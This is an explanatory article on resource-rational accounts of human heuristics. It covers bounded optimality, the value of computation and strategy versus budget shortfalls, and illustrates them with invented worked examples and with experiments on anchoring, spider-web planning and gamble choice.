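# Human heuristics as the best use of limited computation, and what more computation would add

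## What does it mean for a heuristic to be optimal given limited computation?

Resource rationality is a theory in cognitive science about why people use mental shortcuts. Its defenders hold that working out the best possible answer often takes more time and effort than the improvement is worth, and that the shortcuts people use are close to the best ones a human brain could run. The theory grew out of about seventy years of work in economics, psychology and artificial intelligence. *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Lieder, Callaway and Griffiths, 2026) is a book-length account of it.

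Suppose a man gets into a taxi before deciding where to eat, and the meter is running. He could name the place he went to last time, pick the first restaurant on a list that looks good, or compare every restaurant in town on price, distance and reviews. The first two are heuristics, which are procedures for judging or deciding that use little information or computation and do not guarantee the best answer. The payoff, or utility, is how much the dinner is worth to him. His computation budget is the time, memory and mental operations he can use to decide, and the meter charges him for the time he uses.

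Say that the three methods take him 0, 2 and 15 minutes, and lead on average to dinners he values at $20, $26 and $30 (all invented figures). Subtracting the fare he runs up while thinking gives this:

| Method | Meter at 10 cents a minute | Meter at $1 a minute | Meter at $5 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual place | $20.00 | $20 | $20 |
| First good one on the list | $25.80 | $24 | $16 |
| Compare everything | $28.50 | $15 | –$45 |

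Suppose someone is choosing where to have dinner, and each minute he spends deciding costs him money. If a minute costs ten cents, he should compare every place. If it costs a dollar, he should take the first good one he considers. If it costs five dollars, he should pick his usual place without further thought, even though either of the other methods would find him a better dinner.

### From economic man to bounded optimality

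Economists traditionally ignored the computation that choosing requires. Their "economic man" knows his options, has stable preferences, and can calculate which option ranks highest. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon objected that there was no evidence that anyone performs these calculations in choices of any complexity. He proposed a simpler chooser, who sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory and takes the first satisfactory one, a strategy called satisficing. His example was a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. The seller can check each offer against that figure as it arrives, without ranking all possible prices. Simon called this threshold an aspiration level.

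Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. By looking only for clearly won positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in two sample positions. The phrase "bounded rationality" came later, in a 1957 book, according to Competition Policy International, which reprinted the paper.

Two remarks in Simon's paper anticipate most of what followed. He wrote that part of what we call the environment may lie "within the skin of the biological organism", meaning that a theorist should treat the brain's limits as fixed conditions of the problem. He also warned that the approximations people use may not be the best ones, even among those simple enough for them to handle. Satisficing by itself does not determine how high the aspiration level should be, or whether a quite different procedure would do better for the same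 effort.

Psychologists then spent decades documenting mistakes in people's reasoning. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, trace this work to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whose experiments in the 1970s showed people breaking the rules of probability in systematic ways. In anchoring, for example, a person's estimate stays too close to the number they started from. In base-rate neglect, people ignore how common something is when judging how likely it is. Tversky and Kahneman attributed such biases to fast but fallible heuristics. But the claim that people use shortcuts because their minds are limited is compatible with almost any behaviour. Lieder and Griffiths argue that researchers have now proposed so many heuristics that it is often hard to predict which one a person will use in a new situation.

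Another psychologist, John Anderson, took the opposite approach in his rational analysis, which he set out in 1990. The modeller starts with the problem a mental faculty has to solve, works out the ideal solution, and checks whether people behave that way. Anderson's main example was memory. A stored fact is more likely to be useful again if it has come up often and recently, so a well-designed memory should make such facts quick to retrieve, and human memory does. But the modeller is supposed to assume as few computational limits as possible, so rational analysis explains little about the errors those limits cause.

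*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) describes an automated system in an intensive-care unit that must decide whether to give a costly treatment to a patient who is struggling to breathe. Computing for longer gives the system a more precise estimate of the patient's condition, but it also prolongs the patient's distress. When Horvitz discounted the value of the answer for this delay, its net value rose with computing time, peaked and then fell. The system should act at the peak, even though further computation would still improve the estimate.

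Horvitz then compared two ways of computing the estimate. Repeated random sampling started slowly but ended up more precise. The other method dropped the less important links from the medical model and gave a usable answer sooner. Sampling reached a higher peak net value when delay was moderately harmful, but the cruder method's peak was higher when the patient's oxygen began to fall dangerously. Horvitz used the term "bounded optimality" for a system that picks whichever of its available methods gives the highest net value in the circumstances.

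*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) formally defines what it means to be optimal given limited computation. It starts from perfect rationality, which means always taking the action with the highest expected utility given the information so far. No machine achieves this in an environment of any difficulty, because computing takes time and the environment can change in the meantime. A chess program that searched every line to the end would find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time.

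Bounded optimality is a standard for programs rather than individual actions. For a given machine M and range of environments, each program's score is the expected utility of everything that happens when M runs it, including delays. A program with the highest score is bounded-optimal for that machine and those environments. For example, a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. A much smaller number of these play legal chess, and at least one of those has the best expected tournament result. Nobody knows which one, but it exists, so the machine can meet the standard.

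Scoring programs also avoids a regress. An agent that had to find the best line of thought for every decision would need to think about how to think, which is often harder than the original problem. A program's score already includes the time it spends deciding how to think.

Russell and Subramanian also use the example of keeping a taxi waiting. They considered an agent with a set of decision procedures, each of which has a running time t and yields an action of expected quality q. Each unit of time reduces the action's value by c. They proved that the bounded-optimal program runs only the procedure with the largest value of q − ct. The table above applies this theorem to choosing a restaurant.

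### The definition for people

Lieder and Griffiths apply the same idea with a brain in place of the computer. Their full version ranks whole minds over whole lifetimes, which no one can calculate, so they cut life into episodes and ask which heuristic is best for a single judgement or decision. The resource-rational heuristic h\* is

**h\* = the h in H(B) that maximises E[u(result)] – E[cost(t, ρ, λ)]**

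H(B) is the set of heuristics that a brain B can execute, so it represents the brain's computational limits. A brain has a small number of basic operations, each of which takes time. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that these include counting and recalling a memory, but not applying Bayes' theorem (the exact rule for updating a probability on new evidence). H(B) excludes any procedure that needs an operation the brain lacks, however good its answers would be.

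The term u(result) is the utility of the resulting judgement or choice. E is the expected value, an average over the situations the person could be in, given their observations, initial beliefs and environment. The best rule therefore depends on the environment. "Take the first good-looking restaurant" may be the best rule in a town where most restaurants are decent, but a poor one on a street of tourist traps. Even in the first town, the rule will sometimes lead to a bad dinner, which does not show that the rule was wrong.

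In the cost term, t is how long the heuristic takes, ρ is the amount of mental resources it uses, and λ is the value of a unit of those resources per unit of time. This is an opportunity cost, because attention used for this decision is not available for the next one. Lieder's *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality* gives a simpler version for choosing between strategies, which has the same form as q – ct. The best strategy has the highest expected reward minus γ times the expected time, where γ is the value of a unit of time.

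The formula assumes a mind perfectly fitted to its true environment. Lieder and Griffiths relax this assumption in a second version, where the best heuristic is the one that performs best given the possibly incomplete information that experience and evolution have provided about the environment. They add that even a resource-rational mind may have to use heuristics to choose its heuristics.

Lieder and Griffiths add that people do not have to solve this maximisation problem themselves, since finding the best shortcut would take far more thought than the shortcut saves. They propose that evolution, childhood development and learning have already done most of the searching, and have left people with simple rules that they can apply without knowing why the rules work. The man in the taxi, for example, needs only a habit that suits situations where a meter is running.

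Lieder and Griffiths also caution that it is "too early to know how resource-rational people really are", and they present their approach mainly as a method for producing precise models. Psychologists test such a model by computing the best heuristic for a task and checking whether people use it. Which heuristic is best depends heavily on H(B) and λ, and a researcher who can freely adjust a brain's supposed limits can make almost any behaviour look optimal. Lieder and Griffiths therefore want independent measurements of those limits before anyone treats the result as a standard for judging people.

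### When to stop thinking

The formula ranks whole procedures. A closely related idea applies to a single step of thought. The value of computation is the expected improvement in a decision from one more step of thinking, minus what that step costs:

**value of computation = E[value of the best option after the step] – value of the best option now – cost of the step**

The resulting rule is to take the step with the highest value, and to stop and act when no step has a positive value. *Learning to select computations* (2017) credits this formulation to 1991 work by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald.

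Suppose the man in the taxi expects restaurant A to be worth $26 and restaurant B $24, and reading a review of B costs him $1 on the meter. If the review is equally likely to raise his estimate of B to $30 or lower it to $18, then half the time he will switch to B and get $30, and half the time he will stay with A and get $26. The average is $28, a gain of $2 for $1, so he should read the review. If the review could move his estimate of B only to $25 or $23, he would choose A either way. He would still learn something about B, but it could not change his choice, so reading the review would gain him nothing and cost him $1.

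Looking only one step ahead can mislead, though. Suppose reviews cost ten cents each and every review moves B up or down by $1.50. One review cannot lift B above $26, so a chooser who considers only the next step will stop. Two good reviews in a row would lift B to $27, which happens a quarter of the time, for an average gain of 25 cents. If he reads the second review only when the first is good, he spends 15 cents on average, leaving a net gain of 10 cents. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) shows that, in general, whenever the one-step rule favors more thinking, so does the best policy, but a chooser who follows the one-step rule tends to stop too soon. The exact definition in *Learning to select computations* therefore counts the later steps that a computation makes possible, along with their costs.

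Hay and colleagues also show that the best policy takes, on average, no more steps than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a step. If knowing exactly how good each restaurant would be tonight could improve the man's dinner by $5 on average, and each step costs $1, the best policy takes at most five steps on average. In a single run where the evidence keeps cancelling out, though, it can continue for longer than the decision seems to be worth.

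Researchers still use the rule, and now also apply it to language models. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) uses it to specify when a model should stop reasoning and answer, and *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) adapts it to the question of whether considering a wider range of hypotheses is worth the extra computation.

### Two shortfalls

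Every machine has a bounded-optimal program, so a heuristic can be optimal in this sense and still perform poorly. For example, even the best chess program that a pocket calculator can run would play badly.

The resource-rational heuristic delivers the best result people could achieve on their own computational budget. The strategy shortfall is the difference between that result and what people actually achieve. The budget shortfall is the difference between that result and the full-computation optimum, which is the best expected result for an agent that has the same information but can compute without limit and for free.

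With the meter at $1 a minute, the best the man can do is $24, by taking the first good restaurant. If he scrolls past it and ends up with $22, his strategy shortfall is $2. An agent with the same listings and tastes but instant computation might find him a dinner worth $31 and run up no fare. The budget shortfall is then $7, the gap between $31 and $24, of which $5 comes from the better dinner and $2 from the fare saved. Neither shortfall includes what the agent could gain by knowing more. If the best chef in town has gone home sick and no listing mentions it, even the fastest agent is left with some error, the irreducible error.

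One shortfall can be zero while the other is large. If the meter goes up to $5 a minute and the man goes straight to his usual place, he has done exactly what he should, so his strategy shortfall is zero. But his budget shortfall has grown to $11.

Lieder draws this as a pyramid of possible minds, with better performance higher up and a thick line across it marking what a human brain can manage. Defenders of resource rationality claim that people sit close to the line, meaning that the strategy shortfall is small. The line itself could still be far from the top. Lieder and Griffiths note that even if people's heuristics proved optimal for their limits, one could still ask whether evolution "should have equipped us with better brains". For a brain, the answer depends partly on metabolism, since firing neurons takes so much energy that only about 1% of them can be highly active at once. An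 agent that needs more or fewer resources for the same computation could sit at a very different height. Whether it would choose much better than people on the same problems, or only slightly better, depends on the size of the budget shortfall.

*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) defined the "expected value of perfect computation" as what a reasoner would gain by instantly finishing the rest of its calculation. Its example was a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who may need a mechanical ventilator. Using one unnecessarily can lead to a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia, while missing respiratory failure can lead to cardiac arrest. The right choice depends on whether the probability of respiratory failure is above a certain threshold.

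Their program kept an upper and a lower bound on that probability and halved the gap between them about every 36 seconds. Finishing the calculation could take nearly half an hour, with 144 subproblems to solve at 12 seconds each. In preliminary tests the program captured a large fraction of the value of perfect computation well before the end, because a yes-or-no decision needs only enough precision to tell which side of the threshold the answer is on. After the first few minutes, more computing power would have added little on that problem. Simon's chess player, by contrast, has looked at fewer than 100 lines out of 10²⁴. He may have found a winning move or missed one, and he cannot judge from those lines how much the others were worth.

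## How is the best heuristic for a limited mind worked out, and do people use it?

The formula for h\* defines the best heuristic for a brain but does not identify it. To find it for a particular task, psychologists follow a procedure that Lieder and Griffiths call resource-rational analysis. It has five steps:

1. Describe what the mind is trying to do as a problem with an ideal solution.
2. Propose what kind of procedure a brain might use to approximate that solution, what its operations cost, and how much a more accurate answer is worth.
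3. Calculate which procedure of that kind strikes the best balance between accuracy and cost.
4. Compare its behaviour with people's.
5. Where the two differ, revise the assumptions from steps 1 and 2 and start again, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

Step 3 is mathematics, but step 2 is mostly educated guesswork, because nobody has a complete list of the operations a brain can perform or knows how much time and effort each one takes. Lieder and Griffiths allow researchers to end an analysis even if people still fall well short of the model, as long as the researchers have made a reasonable attempt to get the limits right. But Lieder and Griffiths set no maximum number of revisions, so a match is stronger evidence when the researchers predicted it than when they adjusted the model until it fitted.

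Researchers have applied the method to several tasks, including estimating numbers, planning ahead, and deciding after imagining only a few outcomes. Estimation is the simplest example.

### Why the best estimate can still be biased

When asked how long Mars takes to orbit the sun, many people start from the 365 days of an Earth year and adjust upwards. They tend to stop before they reach the correct answer, 687 days. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman asked whether stopping early could be the right thing for a slow brain to do, in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*.

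They began by defining the ideal estimate. A person's vague knowledge about the quantity makes some numbers more plausible than others, and the ideal estimate is the one with the smallest expected error given that knowledge. They then assumed that a brain cannot calculate this estimate directly, but can change its current estimate by a random amount and compare the plausibility of the new number with that of the old one. If the new number is more plausible, the brain keeps it. If it is less plausible, the brain keeps it with a probability equal to its plausibility divided by that of the old number, so it keeps a number that is a third as plausible a third of the time.

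Statisticians call this the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. After enough nudges, the starting number no longer matters, and the estimate lands on each number as often as its probability given what the person knows. Statisticians often run the algorithm for thousands of nudges and discard the early results, which are still too close to the starting number. A person with other things to do doesn't have time for that many nudges.

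Bias here means the distance between the average estimate and the ideal one. Under mild conditions, the upper bound on the bias shrinks by a constant factor with each step, and in Lieder and colleagues' simulations the bias itself shrank in the same way. The early steps therefore remove far more bias than the later ones, although every step takes the same amount of computation.

Suppose that someone's first guess about a bus is 16 minutes out, that each step halves the remaining error, and that each minute of error costs one point. The table shows the error cost plus the cost of thinking for three prices per step (all invented figures):

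| Steps | Minutes of error left | Total cost at 0.3 points a step | Total cost at 1.5 points a step | Total cost at 3 points a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 8 | 8.3 | 9.5 | 11 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.6 | 7 | **10** |
| 3 | 2 | 2.9 | **6.5** | 11 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.2 | 7 | 13 |
| 5 | 0.5 | **2.0** | 8 | 15.5 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 2.05 | 9.25 | 18.25 |

With a penalty of 1.5 points per step, this person should take three steps and accept an estimate that is still two minutes too close to the anchor. If the penalty rises to 3 points per step, they should take two steps and accept an error of four minutes. If the step penalty stays at 1.5 points but the penalty for error doubles, a fourth step becomes worthwhile.

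In general, the total cost after n steps is

**D·rⁿ + c·n**

where D is the distance from the anchor to the ideal estimate, r is the fraction of the error that survives each step, and c is the cost of a step in units of error. One more step saves D·rⁿ·(1 – r) and costs c. The saving keeps shrinking towards zero while c stays the same, so at some point the next step costs more than it saves, and there is always some error left at that point. If n could be any number and not just a whole one, the error left at the best stopping point would be c/ln(1/r). The error disappears completely only if thinking is free.

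D does not appear in that last expression. People who knew how far their anchor was from the answer would take more steps from a distant anchor and finish just as close, but they would then already know the answer. In a later version of the model, the person therefore chooses the number of steps in advance, using the number that works best on average for questions of that kind. A fixed number of steps removes a fixed share of the distance, so the remaining bias grows in proportion to the anchor's distance from the answer.

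Lieder and colleagues found that, over a large range of penalties, the best number of steps was about ten or fewer, perhaps a hundredth of what statisticians would use. The remaining bias was often harmless. For example, it had almost no effect on the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions unless it pushed the estimated probability across 50%. A rough probability was enough for the ventilator decision for the same reason.

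### What fitting the model to old data can show

Lieder and colleagues first tried the model on published data. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich had asked 54 people to estimate six quantities, including the orbit of Mars and the freezing point of vodka, and had asked another group for the range of plausible answers. On most questions, the average estimate was closer to the obvious anchor than the middle of that range was. The model had one free parameter, the penalty for a step of adjustment relative to the penalty for an error. It reproduced the pattern across the six questions with a correlation of about 0.95, and it identified the one question on which people had adjusted far enough.

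Epley and Gilovich had also found that people adjusted less while trying to remember a string of eight letters. When Lieder and colleagues fitted the model to these data, the penalty for each step of adjustment was 0.31 for people who were memorising letters and 0.18 for those who were not. The difference is in the expected direction, since thinking should take more effort when the mind is busy.

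These fits are weaker evidence than they look, because nobody independently measured the penalty for each step of thinking. In the original model, memorising letters less than doubled that penalty. When the researchers later fitted a revised model to the same letter-string experiment, memorising letters raised the penalty about 1,500-fold, from 0.003% of the penalty for a unit of error to 4.58%. Both models matched the data reasonably well. The revised model also needed very different numbers of steps for different experiments, from 5 to 1,000 in one case, depending on whether the participants were paid for accuracy. A better test would have the researchers set the penalties themselves.

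### The bus experiments

In *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and Goodman (2018) ran two online experiments about catching a bus. Participants saw the timetable, ten actual departure times, and the time a commuter reached the stop. They then clicked on a timeline to predict when he would get on a bus. If he had just missed one, he would have to wait for the next.

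Participants could earn up to 100 points, worth one cent, for each prediction. In some rounds they lost 30 points for every second they took, and a falling red bar on the screen showed the loss. In some rounds they lost 10 points for each unit of error. Everyone made 20 predictions under each of the four combinations (no penalty, time only, error only, and both), in random order. There was no deadline, so participants decided how long to think.

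The researchers analysed the 24 of 30 participants who had understood the task. These participants overestimated short delays and underestimated long ones, as if they had started from an anchor of about 7.5 minutes and moved 41% of the way to the true delay. The researchers had only inferred this anchor from the answers, so they ran another version in which they supplied one. Before each prediction, they asked whether the commuter would leave before or after a stated time, which was early on half the trials and late on the other half. The analysis includes 43 of the 60 people who took part in this version. The late anchor raised their average prediction from 10.0 to 12.1 minutes, which shows that the anchor influenced them.

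This is how far participants moved from the anchor towards the true departure time:

| What cost points | Participants started from their own anchor | Researchers supplied the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Neither | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Both | 42.5% | 32.0% |
| Errors only | 57.8% | 44.4% |

The model predicts the least adjustment when participants lose points only for time, the most when they lose points only for errors, and an amount in between in the other two conditions. Both experiments found this pattern. Participants also answered faster and less accurately when the penalty for time was high. The researchers set the penalties and made the prediction before collecting the data, so this result cannot come from adjusting the model to fit.

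The sizes of the adjustments are harder to interpret. When participants lost points only for taking time, they could earn the most by clicking anywhere immediately, yet they still moved about a fifth of the way to the answer. When they couldn't lose points at all, every prediction earned the full 100, and they moved almost halfway. Perhaps they wanted to be right for its own sake, or found it easier to keep doing what they had done in other rounds. Whatever the reason, points were not the only thing that influenced how far they moved.

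Some of the apparent anchoring in the experiments must be irreducible error, because the computer drew each true departure time at random from the times that were still possible. Suppose that a commuter is equally likely to leave at 2 or 12 minutes past. A perfect reasoner might predict 7 minutes past, which is too late half the time and too early the other half. On a graph of predictions against true times, this reasoner would also appear to stay too close to the middle. An adjustment of 57.8% therefore does not mean that people stopped 42% short of the best possible estimate. Irreducible error does not explain why adjustment changed with the costs, since the departure times were equally unpredictable in every condition.

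Earlier researchers had found that paying people for accuracy reduced anchoring when they started from their own number, but usually not when the experimenter supplied one. Epley and Gilovich concluded that supplied anchors work through a different mental process. The revised model gives a simpler explanation. People know less about the quantities they are asked to estimate in the questions with supplied anchors, so they are often unsure which way to adjust, and an extra step is almost as likely to move them away from the correct answer as toward it.

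To test this, the researchers fitted the number of steps to questions where people came up with their own anchors, which gave five steps without payment and nine with it. They then used the same numbers for questions that gave people an anchor, and the model's adjustment was about 44% with or without payment. The model predicted the size of payment's effect less accurately. When people came up with their own anchors, payment increased adjustment by about 13% in the model and 33% in the experiment. In the bus task, where participants had learned the timetable from examples, payment did make them adjust further from an anchor they were given.

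Many other procedures that improve an answer step by step with diminishing returns predict the same pattern as the one found in the bus experiments, so the results do not show that people nudge numbers at random. Lieder and colleagues note that they used only two levels of each cost. People might add steps gradually as errors become more expensive, as the model implies, or they might just switch between a quick way of estimating and a careful one.

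### Planning as a choice of what to think about

To estimate a number, a person only has to decide when to stop thinking, but to plan, they also have to decide what to think about next. A chess player can follow one promising line for ten moves or look briefly at ten different moves, and what they find affects where they should look next.

No one can watch a person's thoughts, so a team of psychologists built a game in which people plan by clicking. The player moves a spider outward from the centre of a web. The web has four arms, each with two circles in a row and then a fork to two end circles, which makes 16 circles and eight possible routes. Each circle hides –10, –5, +5 or +10 points, all equally likely. Before moving, the player can click on circles to reveal their values, but has to wait three seconds after each click. In the basic version, the player can only click on circles next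 to the starting point or next to a circle already revealed. The spider then makes three moves and collects the points on its route, and every two points are worth one cent.

Each click stands for one step of thought, and the three-second wait stands for the time that step takes. Before any clicks, every route is worth 0 points on average. If the player reveals the first circle on one arm and it holds +10 or +5, they take that arm. If it holds a loss, they take another arm, which is still worth 0 on average. One click therefore raises the average to (10 + 5 + 0 + 0)/4, or 3.75 points. A player who values three seconds at more than 3.75 points should set off without clicking.

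After that it gets complicated, because the value of a click depends on what the player might do with the next one. The psychologists treated the whole sequence of clicks as a decision problem in its own right, separate from the problem of moving the spider. If b is everything the player has revealed so far, then

**V(b) = the larger of R(b) and the highest value, over all possible clicks, of E[V(b after the click)] – λ**

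If the player stops now, they get R(b), the expected value of the best route given b, counting each hidden circle as its average. The other term is what they can expect if they make the most useful click and continue in the best way from there, minus the click's cost λ. This is the value of computation again, with all later steps included.

When the player has revealed every circle, they can only stop, so V(b) equals R(b). A computer can start there and work backwards through states with fewer revealed circles, finding the best action in each, until it reaches the state where no circles are revealed. The web has more than four billion patterns of revealed values, so no participant could have done this calculation. If people click like the optimal planner, they must have arrived at its policy by some easier method, and the psychologists do not know what that method is.

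In this web the optimal planner usually searches best-first, clicking on the route that currently looks most valuable. Best-first clicks make up 75% to 100% of its clicks, depending on the cost of a click. It stops mainly when the best route is far enough ahead of the second best, and to a lesser extent when the best route is good in absolute terms, as in Simon's satisficing.

The planner follows best-first search more closely when clicks cost more. When clicks are expensive, a modest lead is enough to act on, and the route that currently looks best is the most likely to gain one. If clicks are cheap, only an outstanding route justifies stopping early, and the planner is more likely to find one by exploring a new arm than by continuing along a route that has turned out to be merely good.

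### What people did in the basic game

The psychologists recruited 104 people and analysed data from 95, who each played 25 webs. On average, 81.5% of their clicks were on a route that looked best at the time, compared with 51.7% for a program that clicked at random. People who clicked less, presumably because they minded clicking more, also followed best-first search more closely, as the model predicts. When participants stopped clicking depended more on how far ahead the best route was than on how good it was. But that lead affected their stopping much less than it affected the optimal planner's, with a statistical weight of 1.68 against 4.64.

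The psychologists compared the optimal planner with 48 heuristics, which they made by combining three orders of search with four shortcuts:

- The search could be best-first, breadth-first (looking one move ahead everywhere, then two moves, and so on) or depth-first (following one route to its end before trying another).
- The shortcuts were to stop at a good enough route, to stop when one route had a clear lead, to abandon routes that started badly, and to look only a set number of moves ahead.

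The researchers fitted each model to part of a person's games and used it to predict the clicks in the rest. The optimal planner gave the best predictions for 45 people, some form of best-first search for 41, and other models for nine. In this web, best-first search earns almost as much as the optimal planner for the same number of clicks, so most people planned in a way that was close to the best available, whichever of the two models describes them better.

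The average bonus was $2.43, or 486 points. Everyone started with 100 of these points, so participants earned an average of about 15.4 points on each web. They earned 4.94 points more than random clicking would have with the same number of clicks, and 0.92 fewer than the best possible policy would have. The average score for someone who sees every circle can be calculated from the rules of the game.

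| How the player plans | Average points per web, before costs |
|---|---|
| Clicks at random, as often as participants did | 10.5 |
| Participants | 15.4 |
| Best policy with the same number of clicks | 16.4 |
| Sees all 16 circles | 17.6 |

The strategy shortfall was therefore about 0.9 points. If participants had clicked perfectly and then revealed the entire web, they would have gained another 1.2 points, or just over half a cent. A player who could see everything without clicking would also have saved the waiting time, which people value differently.

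The experiment tests whether people chose the right circles and the right moments to stop, given how much they seemed to mind waiting. It does not test whether they did the right amount of planning, because nobody knows how much a participant minds waiting three seconds. The psychologists therefore chose the λ for each person that best matched how that person clicked, so an impatient player who clicked twice and a patient one who clicked twelve times could both count as optimal.

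### Changing where the important information is

A person who always searched best-first would have looked nearly optimal in the basic game by luck. The psychologists therefore ran another experiment, whose analysis included 298 people, and changed the web so that different search habits would work well. The new web had four separate paths of five circles each, and each participant played in one of three environments.

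In one environment any circle could hold a large value, as before, and best-first search remained close to optimal. In another, only the first circle on each path could hold +20 or –20, and nearly every other circle was worth +1 or –1. The best planner checked the first circle of each path and ignored the rest, as breadth-first search does. In the last environment, each path ended with either +20 (two times in three) or –40. The best planner followed a path to its end, much as in depth-first search, continuing past small losses on the way.

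In the last environment, a complete search adds little. Suppose a player follows one path to its end, stops if they find +20, and otherwise tries the next. If the first three paths are bad, they take the fourth without looking. On average this player makes about seven clicks and earns 19.3 points. Revealing all 20 circles would earn 20.6 points before costs, so the other 13 clicks would gain 1.3 points and add nearly 40 seconds of waiting.

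Participants changed how they searched from one environment to another. In each environment, whichever of the three simple searches suited it also best predicted people's clicks. When the psychologists allowed every combination of shortcuts, the optimal planner still predicted clicks best in the two environments with large values in fixed places. In the environment where large values could be anywhere, best-first search with a rule to stop once one option had a clear lead predicted them considerably better than the optimal planner.

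Another 291 people played a version with the original layout of 16 circles, where they could click on the circles in any order. The largest values were again near the start, near the end or anywhere. When the values grew towards the end, participants usually clicked on an end circle first and worked backwards, as the optimal planner does. People often neglect distant consequences in real life, but these participants had clear rules, 25 rounds of practice and immediate feedback.

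In this version, participants also departed systematically from the optimal model. When large values could be anywhere, the first and second circles on an arm were equally informative, since they lay on the same routes and had the same range of values, so the optimal planner did not favour either. Participants nearly always started with the first circle, and 92.4% of their clicks followed on from a circle they had already revealed, compared with 75.5% for the optimal planner. They seemed to prefer imagining events in the order they would happen. This preference reduced their earnings only slightly, because a planner that only works forwards can earn almost as much as the optimal one in that environment.

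The psychologists then followed step 5 and added a preference for forward search to all their models. To test whether the revised model worked elsewhere, they had people act as travel agents and plan a cheap route between two cities on a map of 11. A night in each city cost $25, $35, $50 or $100, and participants had to type a city's name to see its price. They recruited 137 people and analysed data from 93. With the added preference, the optimal planner predicted people's searches best, but without it breadth-first search did better because it already searches forwards. Participants looked up a city out of order only 7.2% of the time, and did so more often when it was more useful.

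Across the four experiments, the optimal planner predicted people's behaviour best in seven of eight environments, with a preference for searching forwards included where the rules allowed other orders. The psychologists suggest two reasons why it might be sensible to search forwards. In everyday life people often discover their options only by thinking through earlier steps, and it is easier to imagine what an action will lead to than to work out which action would lead to a given result. Both reasons are plausible, but the psychologists proposed them after seeing the data. The experiments show that people have this preference and can override it, but not that it comes from a real limit on the brain.

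### Adapting is weaker than being optimal

In both the bus and the planning experiments, people changed how they thought when the researchers changed which way of thinking worked best, and mostly in the direction the optimal model predicted. This counts against the view that people apply the same few shortcuts everywhere, because someone who always adjusted by 40% or always searched best-first would not have made these changes.

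It is much harder to show that no feasible strategy would have done better. In the bus experiments, someone who only switched between a careful habit and a hasty one would also have adjusted further when errors were penalized more heavily. The researchers did not calculate the highest score a participant could have reached, so the results do not show how much higher people could have scored by thinking differently.

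The planning experiments do include such a comparison, and people scored slightly below the best policy, by 0.9 points. Participants may have had a better strategy available and failed to use it. Or the best policy may need calculations that no brain can do in a few seconds. In that case it was never in H(B), and the real strategy shortfall was smaller or even zero. The click data do not show which explanation is right. They also come from small, predictable webs that stayed on the screen, so players did not need to remember what they had found, as they would have to when planning in their heads.

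People can also take the time and effort of thinking into account and still do the wrong amount of it. Lieder and Griffiths describe experiments in which people repeatedly judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, and try to earn as many points per second as they can. Researchers can calculate how much evidence a person should collect before answering. People collect more than that, so they would earn more points per second by deciding sooner.

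## How far do people fall short of the best strategy for their own resources?

Anyone with a strategy shortfall could do better without more computation, by using the same time and effort differently. The shortfall looked small in the web game, but researchers couldn't tell whether people had clicked often enough. To find out, researchers themselves have to set the penalty for thinking.

### Choosing between gambles

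Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, set such a price for choices between gambles. Each round had six gambles and a bin of 100 balls in four colours, and players knew how many balls there were of each colour. After the player chose a gamble, the computer drew a ball, and its colour determined what the gamble paid. A table held the 24 possible payoffs, one for each gamble and colour, and players had to click on a payoff to see it. Payoffs could be positive or negative and averaged zero, so a player who chose without looking would earn nothing on average.

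The researchers made 50 versions of the game, varying the number of points deducted per click (from zero to eight), the spread of the payoffs, and how unequal the four colours were. Each of the 2,368 participants played 20 rounds of one version.

The value of a click depends heavily on the colours. Suppose that 70 balls are red and 2 are yellow, and that payoffs have a standard deviation of 75 points, the smaller of the two spreads in the experiment. A first click on a red payoff is then worth about 21 points. A first click on a yellow payoff is worth about 0.6, which is less than it costs unless clicks are free. This is the average payoff of the gamble that looks best after a player has opened one row or the whole table, before paying for the clicks (the numbers of balls are invented, and the payoffs follow from the rules):

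| Balls of each colour | Opens the row for one of the likeliest colours (6 clicks) | Opens everything (24 clicks) |
|---|---|---|
| 70, 20, 8, 2 | 67 | 70 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 24 | 48 |

The last 18 clicks add only three points when one colour dominates. When all four colours are equally likely, those clicks double the payoff by adding 24 points, but a deduction of two points per click would take away 36.

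To find the best heuristic for each version, the researchers treated the clicks as a decision problem in their own right, as the psychologists had done with the webs. The table has too many possible states for a computer to work backwards through them all, so they used an approximation:

**value of a click ≈ w₁ · (gain from this click alone) + w₂ · (gain from knowing everything about this gamble) + w₃ · (gain from knowing everything about all six) – w₄ · cost**

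The first gain is too low because it leaves out what later clicks could add. The third is too high because it is calculated as if the player learned everything. The true value lies between them, so the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to one. For each version of the game, a machine-learning program tried 500 sets of weights, tested each on 10,000 simulated decisions, and kept the set that earned the most.

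Nobody had given the program any heuristics to choose from. When the researchers sorted its clicks into groups of similar patterns, they found four:

- **Take-the-best** opens all six payoffs for the likeliest colour and picks the gamble with the highest.
- **Weighted additive** opens nearly everything and works out each gamble's expected payoff.
- **SAT-TTB** opens payoffs for the likeliest colour one at a time and takes the first gamble that looks good enough.
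- **SAT-TTB+** also starts with the likeliest colour, then checks the second likeliest for the most promising gambles.

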